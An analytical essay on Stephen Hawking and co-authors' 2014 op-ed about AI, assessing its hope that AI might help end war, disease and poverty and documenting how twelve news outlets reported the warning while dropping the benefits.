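# Stephen Hawking's 2014 line on AI and the end of war, disease and poverty, and how the press reported it

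## What did the 2014 article say, and who wrote it?

In the spring of 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published a short opinion piece on artificial intelligence (AI). Of what people might achieve with AI's help, they wrote that "the eradication of war, disease, and poverty would be high on anyone's list". Two sentences later, they warned that creating AI might be the last event in human history, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The Independent, a British newspaper, ran the piece on 1 May 2014 under a headline that began with Hawking's name and did not name his co-authors.

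Hawking was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, famous for discovering that black holes evaporate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had co-founded the Future of Life Institute that spring, a non-profit that works on the dangers and benefits of powerful technologies. Frank Wilczek, also a physicist at MIT, won a Nobel Prize in 2004 for work on the strong nuclear force. Russell was the only one of the four who was an AI researcher by profession.

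Wally Pfister's Hollywood thriller *Transcendence* prompted the article. In the film, Johnny Depp plays a dying AI researcher whose wife uploads his mind into a quantum computer. The uploaded researcher makes great advances in medicine and energy but also gains the power to control people's minds. A computer virus eventually destroys both him and the world's technology.

### How it came into print

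*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a book about the future of AI, gives the fullest account of the op-ed's origin. On 15 March 2014, about thirty students, professors and others met at Tegmark's house to decide what the new institute should do first. They agreed to work on bringing AI safety research into the mainstream, and Wilczek suggested starting with an op-ed. Tegmark then recruited Hawking. He also recruited Russell, whom he first met in person that June. After "many edits", The New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected the piece. The authors instead posted it on Tegmark's blog at the Huffington Post, a news site, and Arianna Huffington, who ran the site, replied that she would put it at the top.

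The post, titled "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines", went up on 19 April 2014, the day after the film opened in American cinemas. That was only five weeks after the meeting, so the drafting, edits and rejections must all have happened quickly. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a paper on the debate about superintelligent machines, gives the post's title and date in its reference list. The web address listed there includes Hawking's name, although Tegmark remembers the account as his own.

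Twelve days later The Independent ran its version. The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian non-profit that reposted the opening, listed it under 1 May with all four names. Russell was now second in the byline, ahead of Tegmark. The headline gives Stephen Hawking's name, followed by a remark about the film in quotation marks that ends "are we taking AI seriously enough?" The remark appears nowhere in the op-ed. An editor presumably wrote it, but the quotation marks made it look like something Hawking had said.

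A blog repost from May 2014, *Beware of Super Machines*, preserves the full Huffington Post text. Its last two paragraphs match, word for word, the ones that the blogger Eugene Wei quotes in *We should take Skynet seriously*, so the repost is probably a faithful copy. The Independent's text differs in about a dozen small places. It describes dismissing intelligent machines as potentially "our worst mistake in history" instead of "our worst mistake ever". It omits the statement that the film "debuts this weekend", the word "text" from an imagined "text message" from aliens, and the word "small" from the description of the non-profit institutes listed near the end. A slightly more significant cut is in the closing appeal. In the Huffington Post, the authors asked all of us, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", to think about what to do, and The Independent dropped the quoted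 aside.

The British version of the op-ed changed the sentence about AI's benefits only by using British spelling and adding one "that". The hopeful half was complete in that version, whatever happened to it later.

The Independent's headline dropped a useful word, "superintelligent", which had been in The Huffington Post's title. A superintelligence is a machine intelligence well beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. The body of the op-ed has only looser phrases, such as "highly intelligent machines", so readers of The Independent had to infer what kind of AI it meant. The authors must mean machines that at least match human intelligence, because they write of "success in creating AI" as something still to come, a few lines after praising the AI of 2014.

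### The seven paragraphs

The Independent's version has 519 words, without headline, standfirst (the summary line that editors print between headline and text) and author notes.

| Paragraph | Words | Subject | Wording about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | The film, and the mistake of dismissing intelligent machines | none |
| 2 | 60 | Recent progress in AI | none |
| 3 | 62 | What AI might help people achieve | the benefits sentence (50 words) |
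| 4 | 74 | Weapons and the economy | "great wealth" |
| 5 | 85 | Machines that improve their own design | none |
| 6 | 44 | Loss of control | none |
| 7 | 145 | The alien message and the call for research | "incalculable benefits and risks"; "best or worst thing"; "reaping the benefits" |

The authors start from the film and write that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction is tempting but would be a grave mistake, because AI is advancing fast. Their examples are self-driving cars, a computer's win at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They attribute these advances to an "IT arms race" fuelled by unprecedented investment, and expect them to look minor beside what the coming decades will bring.

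The authors then make the case for AI's benefits in one sentence. They write that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, which AI may provide tools to magnify. They say nobody can predict what people might achieve with it, but an end to war, disease and poverty would be high on the list. The wording is cautious, with "might achieve", "may provide" and "would be high". The authors are listing what people would want from AI, not forecasting that it will end war, and they give no probability, date or method for any of the three items. They end the paragraph with a second, much shorter sentence, calling success in creating AI "the biggest event in human history".

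The fourth paragraph opens with the warning sentence, then describes dangers from the nearest to the most distant in time. In the near term, armed forces are considering weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and the authors note that the United Nations and the campaign group Human Rights Watch have advocated a treaty against them. In the medium term, AI may bring "great wealth and great dislocation" to the economy, a point they take from *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee.

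For the longer term, they argue that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does, so human intelligence is not an upper limit. They then turn to the intelligence explosion, an idea of the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage quoted by Tegmark (2017), Good supposes a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The op-ed includes the repeated self-improvement but not this proviso. Its authors connect the process with the word "singularity", which they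 credit to the writer Vernor Vinge, and with what Depp's character calls "transcendence".

In the sixth paragraph, the authors in effect address the proviso about control. They imagine machines that outwit financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate political leaders and build weapons nobody understands. They then draw the op-ed's most important distinction, between the short term, when the effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long term, when it depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

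The last paragraph, by far the longest, complains of neglect. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, people would hardly reply that they will leave the lights on, but the authors think the world is treating AI more or less this way. They say little serious research goes on outside four non-profit institutes, and they end by asking what everyone can do now to improve the odds.

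Some of the op-ed's writers had ties to two of those four institutes. A University of Cambridge (2014) notice of 6 May lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisory board members of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the first institute on the list. The last, the Future of Life Institute, is Tegmark's own, and its *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* says Hawking was a founding member of its scientific advisory board. The author notes under the op-ed cover university posts, prizes and books but mention neither connection. These ties don't make the complaint about neglect wrong, but readers would have wanted to know about them.

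The benefits paragraph makes up about 12 per cent of the op-ed's length, and the benefits sentence alone just under 10 per cent. The next three paragraphs, on the dangers and how they might arise, take up 203 words, or 39 per cent. Only the third paragraph mentions a benefit on its own. Elsewhere, as the table shows, the op-ed pairs wealth with dislocation, "best" with "worst", and reaping benefits with avoiding risks.

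### Where the hope stops and the warning starts

The hopeful paragraph ends with "biggest event in human history", and the next begins with "Unfortunately, it might also be the last". The second sentence needs the first to make clear what "it" is, but a paragraph break separates them. In an archived copy of the web page, a picture gallery of landmarks in AI also comes between them.

The Independent's editors closed that gap in the standfirst. Its first 27 words are these two sentences, copied exactly and in order, and the other six attribute them to "a group of leading scientists", a group the headline does not credit. But joining the sentences changes the effect of the first. In the op-ed, "biggest event" follows 50 words on what people stand to gain and reads as the high point of that thought, whereas in the standfirst it becomes the first half of a warning. War, disease and poverty appear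 in neither the headline nor the standfirst, so a reader who stopped there would not have known that the authors had mentioned them.

Newspaper editors were not solely to blame for this emphasis. The Cambridge centre, CSER, announced the op-ed as its advisers' effort to highlight "very plausible risks" from AI, and it left out the benefits too. The Cambridge notice of 6 May likewise presented the op-ed as a call for research on possible risks. People on the authors' own side evidently took the warning to be the main point, which is a reasonable reading given how the op-ed divides its space between benefits and risks.

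### Who drafted it

According to Tegmark, Wilczek had the idea and Tegmark did the organising. The introduction to Naff's interview in *Cosmic Quest*, from the same spring, is consistent with this, describing Tegmark as having "rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries". Neither account identifies who wrote which sentences. "Many edits" could mean that all four rewrote the text, or that one wrote it and the others made corrections.

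The wording of the benefits sentence hints that Tegmark may have written it. In a later radio interview, Science Friday's *What Would an A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like in 10,000 Years?*, he made nearly the same argument in nearly the same order: what he loves about civilisation is the product of intelligence, so amplifying intelligence with AI could solve problems we can't solve now. *Life 3.0* also lists the same three problems, "poverty, disease and war", as ones that a powerful enough technology might end for good, though there Tegmark is reporting what speakers at a January 2015 conference had argued.

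But Hawking also used the argument. When he opened a research centre in October 2016, he told the audience that everything civilisation has achieved is a product of human intelligence, according to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016). Both men spoke after the op-ed had appeared, and co-authors are free to reuse a text they have signed, so the parallels cannot establish who had the idea first, and it remains unclear who drafted the benefits sentence.

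"Hawking's line" is shorthand, because the view belongs just as much to his co-authors Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, and the phrasing may well be somebody else's. It is still fair to treat the view as his, since he put his name to the sentence, was listed first in the byline both times and later repeated the reasoning as his own.

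## Is the article's case for AI's benefits a good one?

The op-ed makes its case for AI's benefits almost entirely in the benefits sentence. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. Everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence.
2. AI may provide tools that magnify this intelligence.
3. So the potential benefits are huge, although nobody can predict what people might achieve.
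4. An end to war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list.

The article makes a good argument that AI could do a great deal of good, but it gives little reason to expect an end to war, disease or poverty. The first claim is enough to support its call for research on how to get a good outcome from AI, because large possible gains justify such research even if nobody knows how likely they are.

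Step 4 only ranks wishes, so anyone who writes that Hawking predicted AI would end war has misread it. Still, people rarely list something they think is impossible among the things a technology might do, so the authors presumably thought ending war was at least possible. They gave no reason for this beyond steps 1 and 2.

### What would more intelligence add?

The argument is weakest in the move from steps 1 and 2 to step 3. Vaccines, irrigation and courts took intelligence, but they also took labour, money, time and the cooperation of many people. A goal can require intelligence and still be held back by a lack of something else. Step 1 is also one-sided, because human intelligence produced nerve gas and the hydrogen bomb too. Tools that magnify intelligence could therefore also magnify harm, as the op-ed's later paragraphs make clear.

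In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offers a useful way to think about this. Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour or capital, meaning how much one extra unit adds to output. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what else runs short once intelligence is plentiful. The answers differ a good deal between disease, poverty and war.

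The op-ed's argument works best for disease, because nobody has found a cure for many illnesses. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and he thinks scientists could have made many of these discoveries sooner. His example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known of since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If the delay came from a missing idea, more intelligence should shorten similar delays.

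New drugs must still be tested and delivered after they are discovered. Cells grow only so fast, and a trial of a drug's long-term effects can take decades. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. He argues that better drugs would pass faster, and points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. This is plausible for treatments with large, quick effects, but less convincing for drugs against ageing, because, as he acknowledges, ageing itself takes decades.

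Smallpox shows how long it can take to deliver the benefits of a discovery. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the World Health Organization did not declare the disease eradicated until 1980. The vaccine alone was not enough. Eradication also required money, trained vaccinators and cooperation between governments, including the Cold War rivals, which both supported the final campaign. But intelligence still had plenty to contribute after Jenner's discovery. Freeze-drying produced a vaccine that could survive tropical heat, and in the late 1960s health workers found that they could stop the disease spreading by tracing each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, even where much of the population remained unvaccinated.

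On poverty, the question is whether the world produces too little or shares what it produces too unevenly. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, from November 2026, puts average consumption at about $22 per person per day. People in extreme poverty, which the bank defines as living on less than $3 a day, consume $1.95 on average. They make up roughly a tenth of humanity, so lifting all of them to $3 would take only about half a per cent of the world's consumption. This rough calculation ignores the cost of finding and reaching people, but it suggests that the world already produces enough to end extreme poverty.

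Hawking recognised this problem. In October 2015 he answered a Reddit user's question about machines taking people's jobs. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his reply that, if machines produce everything people need, the outcome "will depend on how things are distributed". Everyone could live in luxury if the wealth is shared, he wrote, but most people could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners successfully lobby against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome. He was discussing jobs rather than the world's poorest people, but his reasoning applies to them too, and it adds a condition that is missing from the benefits sentence.

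But production matters too. Extreme poverty fell from about 60 per cent of the world's population in 1950 to 10 per cent in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. Much of the progress came in East Asia and later South Asia. Between 2000 and 2019, consumption in East Asia and the Pacific grew by more than 6 per cent a year across most income levels. AI that raised output in poor countries could do a lot of good without any redistribution between countries.

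The World Bank also reports that average consumption worldwide has risen by about 70 per cent since 1990, but by only 10 per cent among the extremely poor. This is weaker evidence than it seems that growth fails to reach poor people, because anyone whose consumption rises above $3 a day leaves the group, which keeps the group's average below that line. Where poor people live is better evidence. Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026) reports from the bank's latest poverty study that by 2030, 87 per cent of the extremely poor will be in sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by fragility and conflict, or in both. Many of these places have weak institutions, and better technology may do little for people there unless the institutions improve too.

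The argument is weakest for war, which Hawking left out of his later lists of AI's benefits. Medical researchers share the goal of fighting disease, but opposing armies can both use AI against each other. The article's warning about autonomous weapons is itself a reason to doubt that AI could end war, although the article doesn't make the connection.

War also has causes that cleverness may not remove. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight even though war is costly and both sides would usually do better to settle. One of his answers is that each side hides its true strength and has reason to bluff. Another is that neither can trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance of power shifts. AI might ease the first problem by helping governments estimate each other's strength, but it could make the second worse, since a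 country that pulled ahead in AI might gain power very quickly.

A good reply to all these objections is that people also use intelligence to design institutions and agreements. Treaties, courts and vaccination campaigns are products of human intelligence just as vaccines are, so step 1 covers them. More intelligence can therefore help with social and political problems too. Amodei suggests, for example, that AI could help citizens find common ground, make courts more impartial and help people claim the public services they are entitled to. But designing a fair agreement is easier than getting people to accept it and keep to it. Someone who profits from a war or from cheap labour may understand the better arrangement and still oppose it.

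### Two fuller positions

Amodei's essay is in effect a long version of the benefits sentence, with the forecasts that the op-ed avoided. He imagines AI systems that together amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks what could happen in the five to ten years after they arrive. His confidence falls from one goal to the next:

| Goal | Amodei's view in 2024 | Main obstacle he sees |
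|---|---|---|
| Disease | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | Slow experiments, poor data and the complexity of living things |
| Poverty | "Hopeful, though not confident" about very fast growth in poor countries | Corruption, weak institutions and other human constraints |
| War | "No strong reason" to think AI will favour peace | Conflict is adversarial, and AI can help both sides |

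Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so his optimism about medicine calls for some caution. His doubts about peace go against that interest, which makes them more credible. His plan for peace is for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. That peace would depend on one side's strength, which is far from the eradication of war.

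Amodei has since written more about the risks, without giving up his hopes. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), published in January, he describes the earlier essay as a picture of a civilisation that had already dealt with the dangers. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still thought that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but he called for slower progress in AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was proposing laws to this end, while still opposing a complete pause. There he mentions in passing benefits in medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of life, but not peace. The omission is probably not a change of mind, because the list is brief and in September he had still hoped for a "renaissance of democracy and freedom".

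In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei keeps opening his essays with AI's great potential but asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz has a point about the 2026 essays, but Amodei's 2024 essay argues for the benefits at length. The complaint applies better to the op-ed, which argues for the benefits in only one sentence.

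The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than the technology will. For example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, and sceptics answer that the real obstacle is clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and his colleagues agree about the obstacle but think the sceptics should go on to ask how to make drug testing faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation or by reforming the regulators.

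Kapoor and colleagues link to Amodei's essay as an example of the view that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles away. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who rejects the idea of an instant transformation and spends several paragraphs on trials. The two sides disagree about speed. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many obstacles within a decade, whereas Kapoor and colleagues think much depends on people reforming their institutions.

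Each side can point to an example. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but badly in hospitals. Amodei's example is the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines, but governments had put enormous sums and political effort into them, so it also supports the idea that institutions set the pace of progress. On the evidence so far, Kapoor and his colleagues seem closer to the truth about poverty and war, while disease is a more open question. The op-ed is compatible with either view because it gives no date.

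### Where the three goals stand

For disease, one of the most striking recent results is in diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose and debate diagnoses before settling on one. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that, on simulated versions of very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for generalist doctors with reference materials.

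This is good evidence for step 2, since diagnosis takes a lot of medical reasoning, but it is not evidence that patients live longer. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, the simulation did not establish patient outcomes, and Microsoft has yet to report results from a hospital. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports another objection, that specialists or teams would handle cases this hard in real hospitals. A correct diagnosis also doesn't help much when no treatment exists or the patient can't get one.

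The World Bank (2026) estimated in September that 824 million people, or 10.1 per cent of the world, lived in extreme poverty in 2024. It expects the share to fall only slightly, to 9.8 per cent, in 2026. So years of rapid progress in AI have not yet brought a rapid fall in extreme poverty. But these figures don't isolate AI's effect from those of wars, prices and population growth, and the 2024 figure predates the most capable systems.

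Armed conflict has been increasing. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, recorded 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). The total counts a small conflict the same as the war between Russia and Ukraine, which caused about 62 per cent of the year's battle deaths. It also doesn't show whether AI made any of these conflicts more or less likely. But AI improved enormously between 2014 and 2025 without a matching decline in war, so there is no sign yet that better AI brings peace by itself.

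## Did the press keep the warning and drop the benefits?

The headlines kept the warning and dropped the benefits, and so did most of the articles under them, though a few writers mentioned the hope of ending war, disease and poverty. This finding is based on twelve articles that followed The Independent's version of the op-ed. They are not a random sample, and most come from American websites, so the proportions may not hold for the press as a whole. All twelve writers could have read the full op-ed, so each article can be compared with it to see what the writer kept.

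### What the articles kept

The clearest omission comes from the news agency United Press International (UPI). *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern* (Haynes, 2013) quotes the op-ed's remark that recent achievements "will probably pale" beside those to come, then the sentence that calls success in creating AI the biggest event in human history. (The dateline misprints 2014 as 2013.) In the op-ed, only the benefits sentence, which opens by calling the potential benefits "huge", stands between those two remarks. Haynes misquoted nobody, since the two quotations are in separate paragraphs, but the cut removed only the hopeful part. The website SpaceDaily reprinted the story under that title. UPI's own headline, *Stephen Hawking: Dismissing artificial intelligence would be a mistake*, was calmer.

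Other writers kept only the negative half of the op-ed's balanced phrases. Hawking and his co-authors wrote that humanity faces "potentially the best or worst thing" ever to happen to it. The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, put only "worst thing to happen to humanity" in its headline, although it paraphrased the benefits midway through the article. SlashGear's *Stephen Hawking Is Frightened By Johnny Depp's New Movie* likewise reports that AI might be "among the worst things to happen to humans". Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* mentions only the dislocation from the op-ed's phrase "great wealth and great dislocation".

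TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* mentions no benefits at the top but quotes the op-ed's whole benefits sentence in its last paragraph. The op-ed ends by asking what people can do "to improve the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks". TheBlaze's subheading changed this, still inside quotation marks, to what we can do now "to avoid the risks". In the last paragraph, the writer, Elizabeth Kreft, followed the benefits sentence with "There are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", as if it continued the same thought. In the op-ed, that line comes two paragraphs later and introduces the argument that machines could surpass human brains, so Kreft's version is rosier than the original.

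io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* gives the benefits half a sentence. They "could be huge", according to this science and science fiction blog, but nobody can predict what people might achieve, "both good and bad". Those last four words are io9's own, and war, disease and poverty have disappeared. The Christian Post's *Stephen Hawking Warns Artificial Intelligence Could be 'Worst Mistake in History'* mentions in one clause "the benefits humanity could reap" and names none of them, although it reproduces five of the op-ed's seven paragraphs almost completely.

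But io9 and The Christian Post also left out what the op-ed says about autonomous weapons and the economy, which is mostly bad news. Both quoted at length from the paragraphs on machines that improve themselves. They seem to have chosen the most dramatic material and left out the list of familiar human hopes because it was less dramatic.

Salon's *Stephen Hawking freaks out about artificial intelligence* (2014) leaves out the benefits. So does Deccan Chronicle's *Dr Stephen Hawking warns on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a very short item in an Indian newspaper. Everything the item reports from the op-ed could have come from the standfirst and the first two paragraphs, so its writer may not have read the third. *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence*, a post by Alex on the blog Neatorama, reduces the benefits to a remark that AI "has huge potential".

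Two articles mentioned the benefits near the top. Klee's *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization*, published on the news site Daily Dot as a reply to io9 and others, quotes the benefits sentence in full. A Chinese-language newspaper wrote on 3 May that AI has the potential to eliminate war, disease and poverty, which is slightly stronger than the op-ed's wording. A blog copied that report alongside the UPI story.

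| Outlet | Headline | Benefits sentence? | Where it appears, or the nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPI | "Stephen Hawking: Dismissing artificial intelligence would be a mistake" | No | "Reaping the benefits", in the closing quotation |
| Daily Mail | Includes "worst thing to happen to humanity" | Paraphrased | Midway |
| io9 | "Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'" | No | Half a sentence on "huge" benefits |
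| Salon | "Stephen Hawking freaks out about artificial intelligence" | No | Nothing |
| TheBlaze | "Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots" | Quoted in full | Last paragraph |
| Deccan Chronicle | "Dr Stephen Hawking warns on Artificial Intelligence" | No | Nothing |
| The Christian Post | Includes "Could be 'Worst Mistake in History'" | No | One clause on unnamed benefits |
| SlashGear | "Stephen Hawking Is Frightened By Johnny Depp's New Movie" | No | "Great wealth", in a quotation |
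| Neatorama | "Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence" | No | "Huge potential" |
| Electronic Design | "Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger" | No | "Reaping the benefits", in the closing quotation |
| Daily Dot | "Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization" | Quoted in full | Third paragraph |
| Chinese-language newspaper | "Hawking warns: AI may bring humanity's destruction" (translated) | Paraphrased | Second paragraph |

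None of the twelve headlines mentions a benefit, and all but UPI's and the Daily Dot's present the op-ed as a warning or as a sign of Hawking's fear. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a headline usually has room for one point and the op-ed's main point was that people were neglecting the risks. UPI's headline, for example, omits the benefits and is still accurate. The stronger evidence is that several headline writers changed what the authors had written.

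The body text of eight of the twelve articles never mentions ending war, disease or poverty. Six of those eight at least hint at a benefit, but Salon and Deccan Chronicle do not. So most readers who read past the headline could have learned that the authors saw some good in AI, but not what they hoped it would do.

### How the message changed

The most serious distortion was of the phrase "worst mistake in history". The op-ed said that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be that mistake. UPI wrote that the mistake would be to dismiss the "threat" of AI, which is a fair paraphrase given the rest of the op-ed but narrows its point to the dangers. Deccan Chronicle wrote that the mistake would be to dismiss the film, and io9's headline called AI itself the mistake.

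Salon made the same change in its opening paragraph, writing that Hawking warns that developing real AI could be the mistake. The Christian Post made it in its headline but then quoted the original passage, so an attentive reader could spot the contradiction. Readers of io9 could not, because the article never quotes the passage.

This changes what the op-ed recommends. If AI itself is the mistake, the natural conclusion is that nobody should build it, but the op-ed asks for more research on how to get a good outcome. A defender of the headlines could fairly point out that creating AI would be a terrible mistake if it turned out to be the last event in human history. But the authors didn't write that, and the headlines presented it as a quotation.

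Some writers also dropped the condition from the warning sentence, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Deccan Chronicle reported only that creating AI could be mankind's last great moment, and the openings of the io9 and Neatorama articles omit the condition. Without it, the sentence is closer to a prophecy than a call to act. UPI, The Christian Post, TheBlaze, Electronic Design and the Daily Dot all kept the condition.

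A quotation can include the benefits but still omit the condition on the warning, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The website Notable Quotes reproduces almost all of the benefits sentence, followed by "biggest event in human history", but ends the extract at "it might also be the last". It replaces the op-ed's comma with a full stop, so a reader can't tell that anything is missing.

Notable Quotes, Salon, Deccan Chronicle, SlashGear, Neatorama and the Chinese-language report also credit Hawking alone, and TheBlaze mentions "three colleagues" without naming them. UPI, io9, The Christian Post, Electronic Design and the Daily Dot name all four authors. Leaving out Russell mattered most, because he was the only AI researcher among the four, and without him the op-ed looked like a physicist's opinion about someone else's field.

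### Why the warning won

The Independent's standfirst probably set the tone of the coverage, since io9, Neatorama and Deccan Chronicle all built their reports around its pairing of "biggest event" with the warning. But most of the writers had evidently read further, because the phrase "worst mistake" and the passages about self-improving machines that many of the articles quote aren't in the standfirst. The standfirst also includes the condition missing from the coverage, so it can't explain that omission.

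The op-ed's own emphasis on the dangers matters more, because any short summary is likely to reflect it. Even organisations friendly to its authors emphasised the dangers. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that the op-ed names, posted a notice that quotes the dangers, omits the benefits sentence and mentions only Hawking. CSER's announcement was also about risks. Neither organisation depended on clicks for its income, although both studied these risks and had reason to want people to notice them.

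Still, the op-ed's emphasis doesn't explain why writers kept only half of balanced phrases. "Best or worst" gives each possibility one word, but the Daily Mail's headline kept only "worst".

Hawking's fame explains why so many outlets covered the op-ed and why so many reports left out his co-authors. Andrew Leonard wrote in Salon that the warning was notable "entirely" because it came from Hawking. But fame alone can't explain the preference for the warning, since Hawking had signed the hopeful sentence too. His fame may have made the warning more newsworthy than the hope, because scientists often promise great things from technology and it is more surprising when a celebrated one fears it.

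Editors may also have chosen gloomy headlines because they attract readers. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Upworthy, an American website famous for clickbait, which tested several headlines for each story by showing them to different visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with about 54,000 headlines seen 205 million times in total. It used a standard dictionary of positive and negative words to estimate how such words affected the share of visitors who clicked, adjusting for factors such as headline length and complexity. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while each extra positive word lowered it by 1 per cent.

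This is good evidence that negative wording itself attracts clicks, because the competing headlines belonged to the same story and visitors saw them at random. But the effect is small. At the average click rate of 1.39 per cent, one more negative word would bring in about three extra clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appeared. The 2.3 per cent figure is also for negative words in general, not frightening ones in particular. An editor who wanted clicks had some reason to prefer "worst mistake", but Robertson and colleagues measured what readers clicked on, not why editors chose headlines, so their study can't show that anyone at io9 or Salon was thinking this way.

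The Atlantic, an American magazine, noted that the op-ed drew little attention when the Huffington Post first published it under a "staid" headline. A more exciting presentation may explain why it drew more attention in The Independent. But The Independent also had different readers, and its headline, though hardly frightening, included Hawking's name. These differences could explain the extra attention just as well, and with only two publications to compare, it could also have been luck.

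The op-ed's emphasis and Hawking's fame are probably enough to explain most of what happened in the body text, but not why headline writers moved "worst mistake" to AI or cut "best" from "best or worst". Carelessness and the wish for a striking headline are the most likely causes of these changes, though the articles don't show which mattered more.

### Replies at the time

Leonard's article in Salon was more a rebuttal than a news report. He argued that the op-ed's examples were poor evidence of progress towards real machine intelligence. Self-driving cars, he wrote, came largely from cheap sensors and fast data processing, and machines were hardly closer to thinking than 20 years earlier. People had just become better at applying computing power and pattern matching to large amounts of data. He thought climate change was more likely than AI to destroy civilisation.

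Leonard was right that a phone assistant in 2014 was no sign of imminent superintelligence, but Hawking and his co-authors hadn't claimed it was. Leonard's dismissal of pattern matching now looks mistaken, because systems that learn patterns from huge amounts of data have produced most of AI's progress since. He addressed his advice to "Stephen" and never mentioned Russell or the other co-authors.

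He also took comfort that machines were "still just doing what they're told to do". But a machine can be dangerous without being conscious or disobedient. Electronic Design's writer agreed with much of Leonard's account of the technology, but pointed out that a complex system could produce unpredictable and harmful results while pursuing a goal that people had programmed into it, such as eliminating threats to Washington's airspace.

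Klee criticised the coverage rather than the op-ed. He quoted the benefits sentence, praised the authors' "cool, rational optimism" and noted that they weren't calling for an end to AI research. But he complained that io9's headline made too little of the word "could", and missed the larger problem that io9 had applied "worst mistake" to the wrong thing. Although his article did the most to restore the benefits to the coverage, it reduced the dangers to the idea that computers shouldn't be in charge of nuclear weapons, and left out the op-ed's most serious warning, about the intelligence explosion and the loss of control.

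A stranger reply came from a blogger who wrote as Singularity Utopia and published "The Hawking Fallacy" on 10 May, a name meant to mark fear of advanced AI as irrational. The reasoning is familiar from a post published that March, *AI Risk Analysts are the Biggest Risk* (Singularity Utopia, 2014), which compares fear of AI to xenophobia and argues that it could cause the very conflict it is meant to prevent, because people might try to enslave intelligent machines. The blogger also argues that scarcity causes every human conflict and only advanced AI can end it, and that delay is harmful because old age kills about 100,000 people a day and AI might find a cure.

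Singularity Utopia thus hoped for an end to war, disease and poverty, the three things named in the benefits sentence, and with far more confidence than Hawking and his co-authors. The argument for ignoring the risks is weak, though. It assumes that any sufficiently intelligent machine will be rational and therefore won't want to harm people, but a machine could reason well while pursuing a goal that is bad for them.

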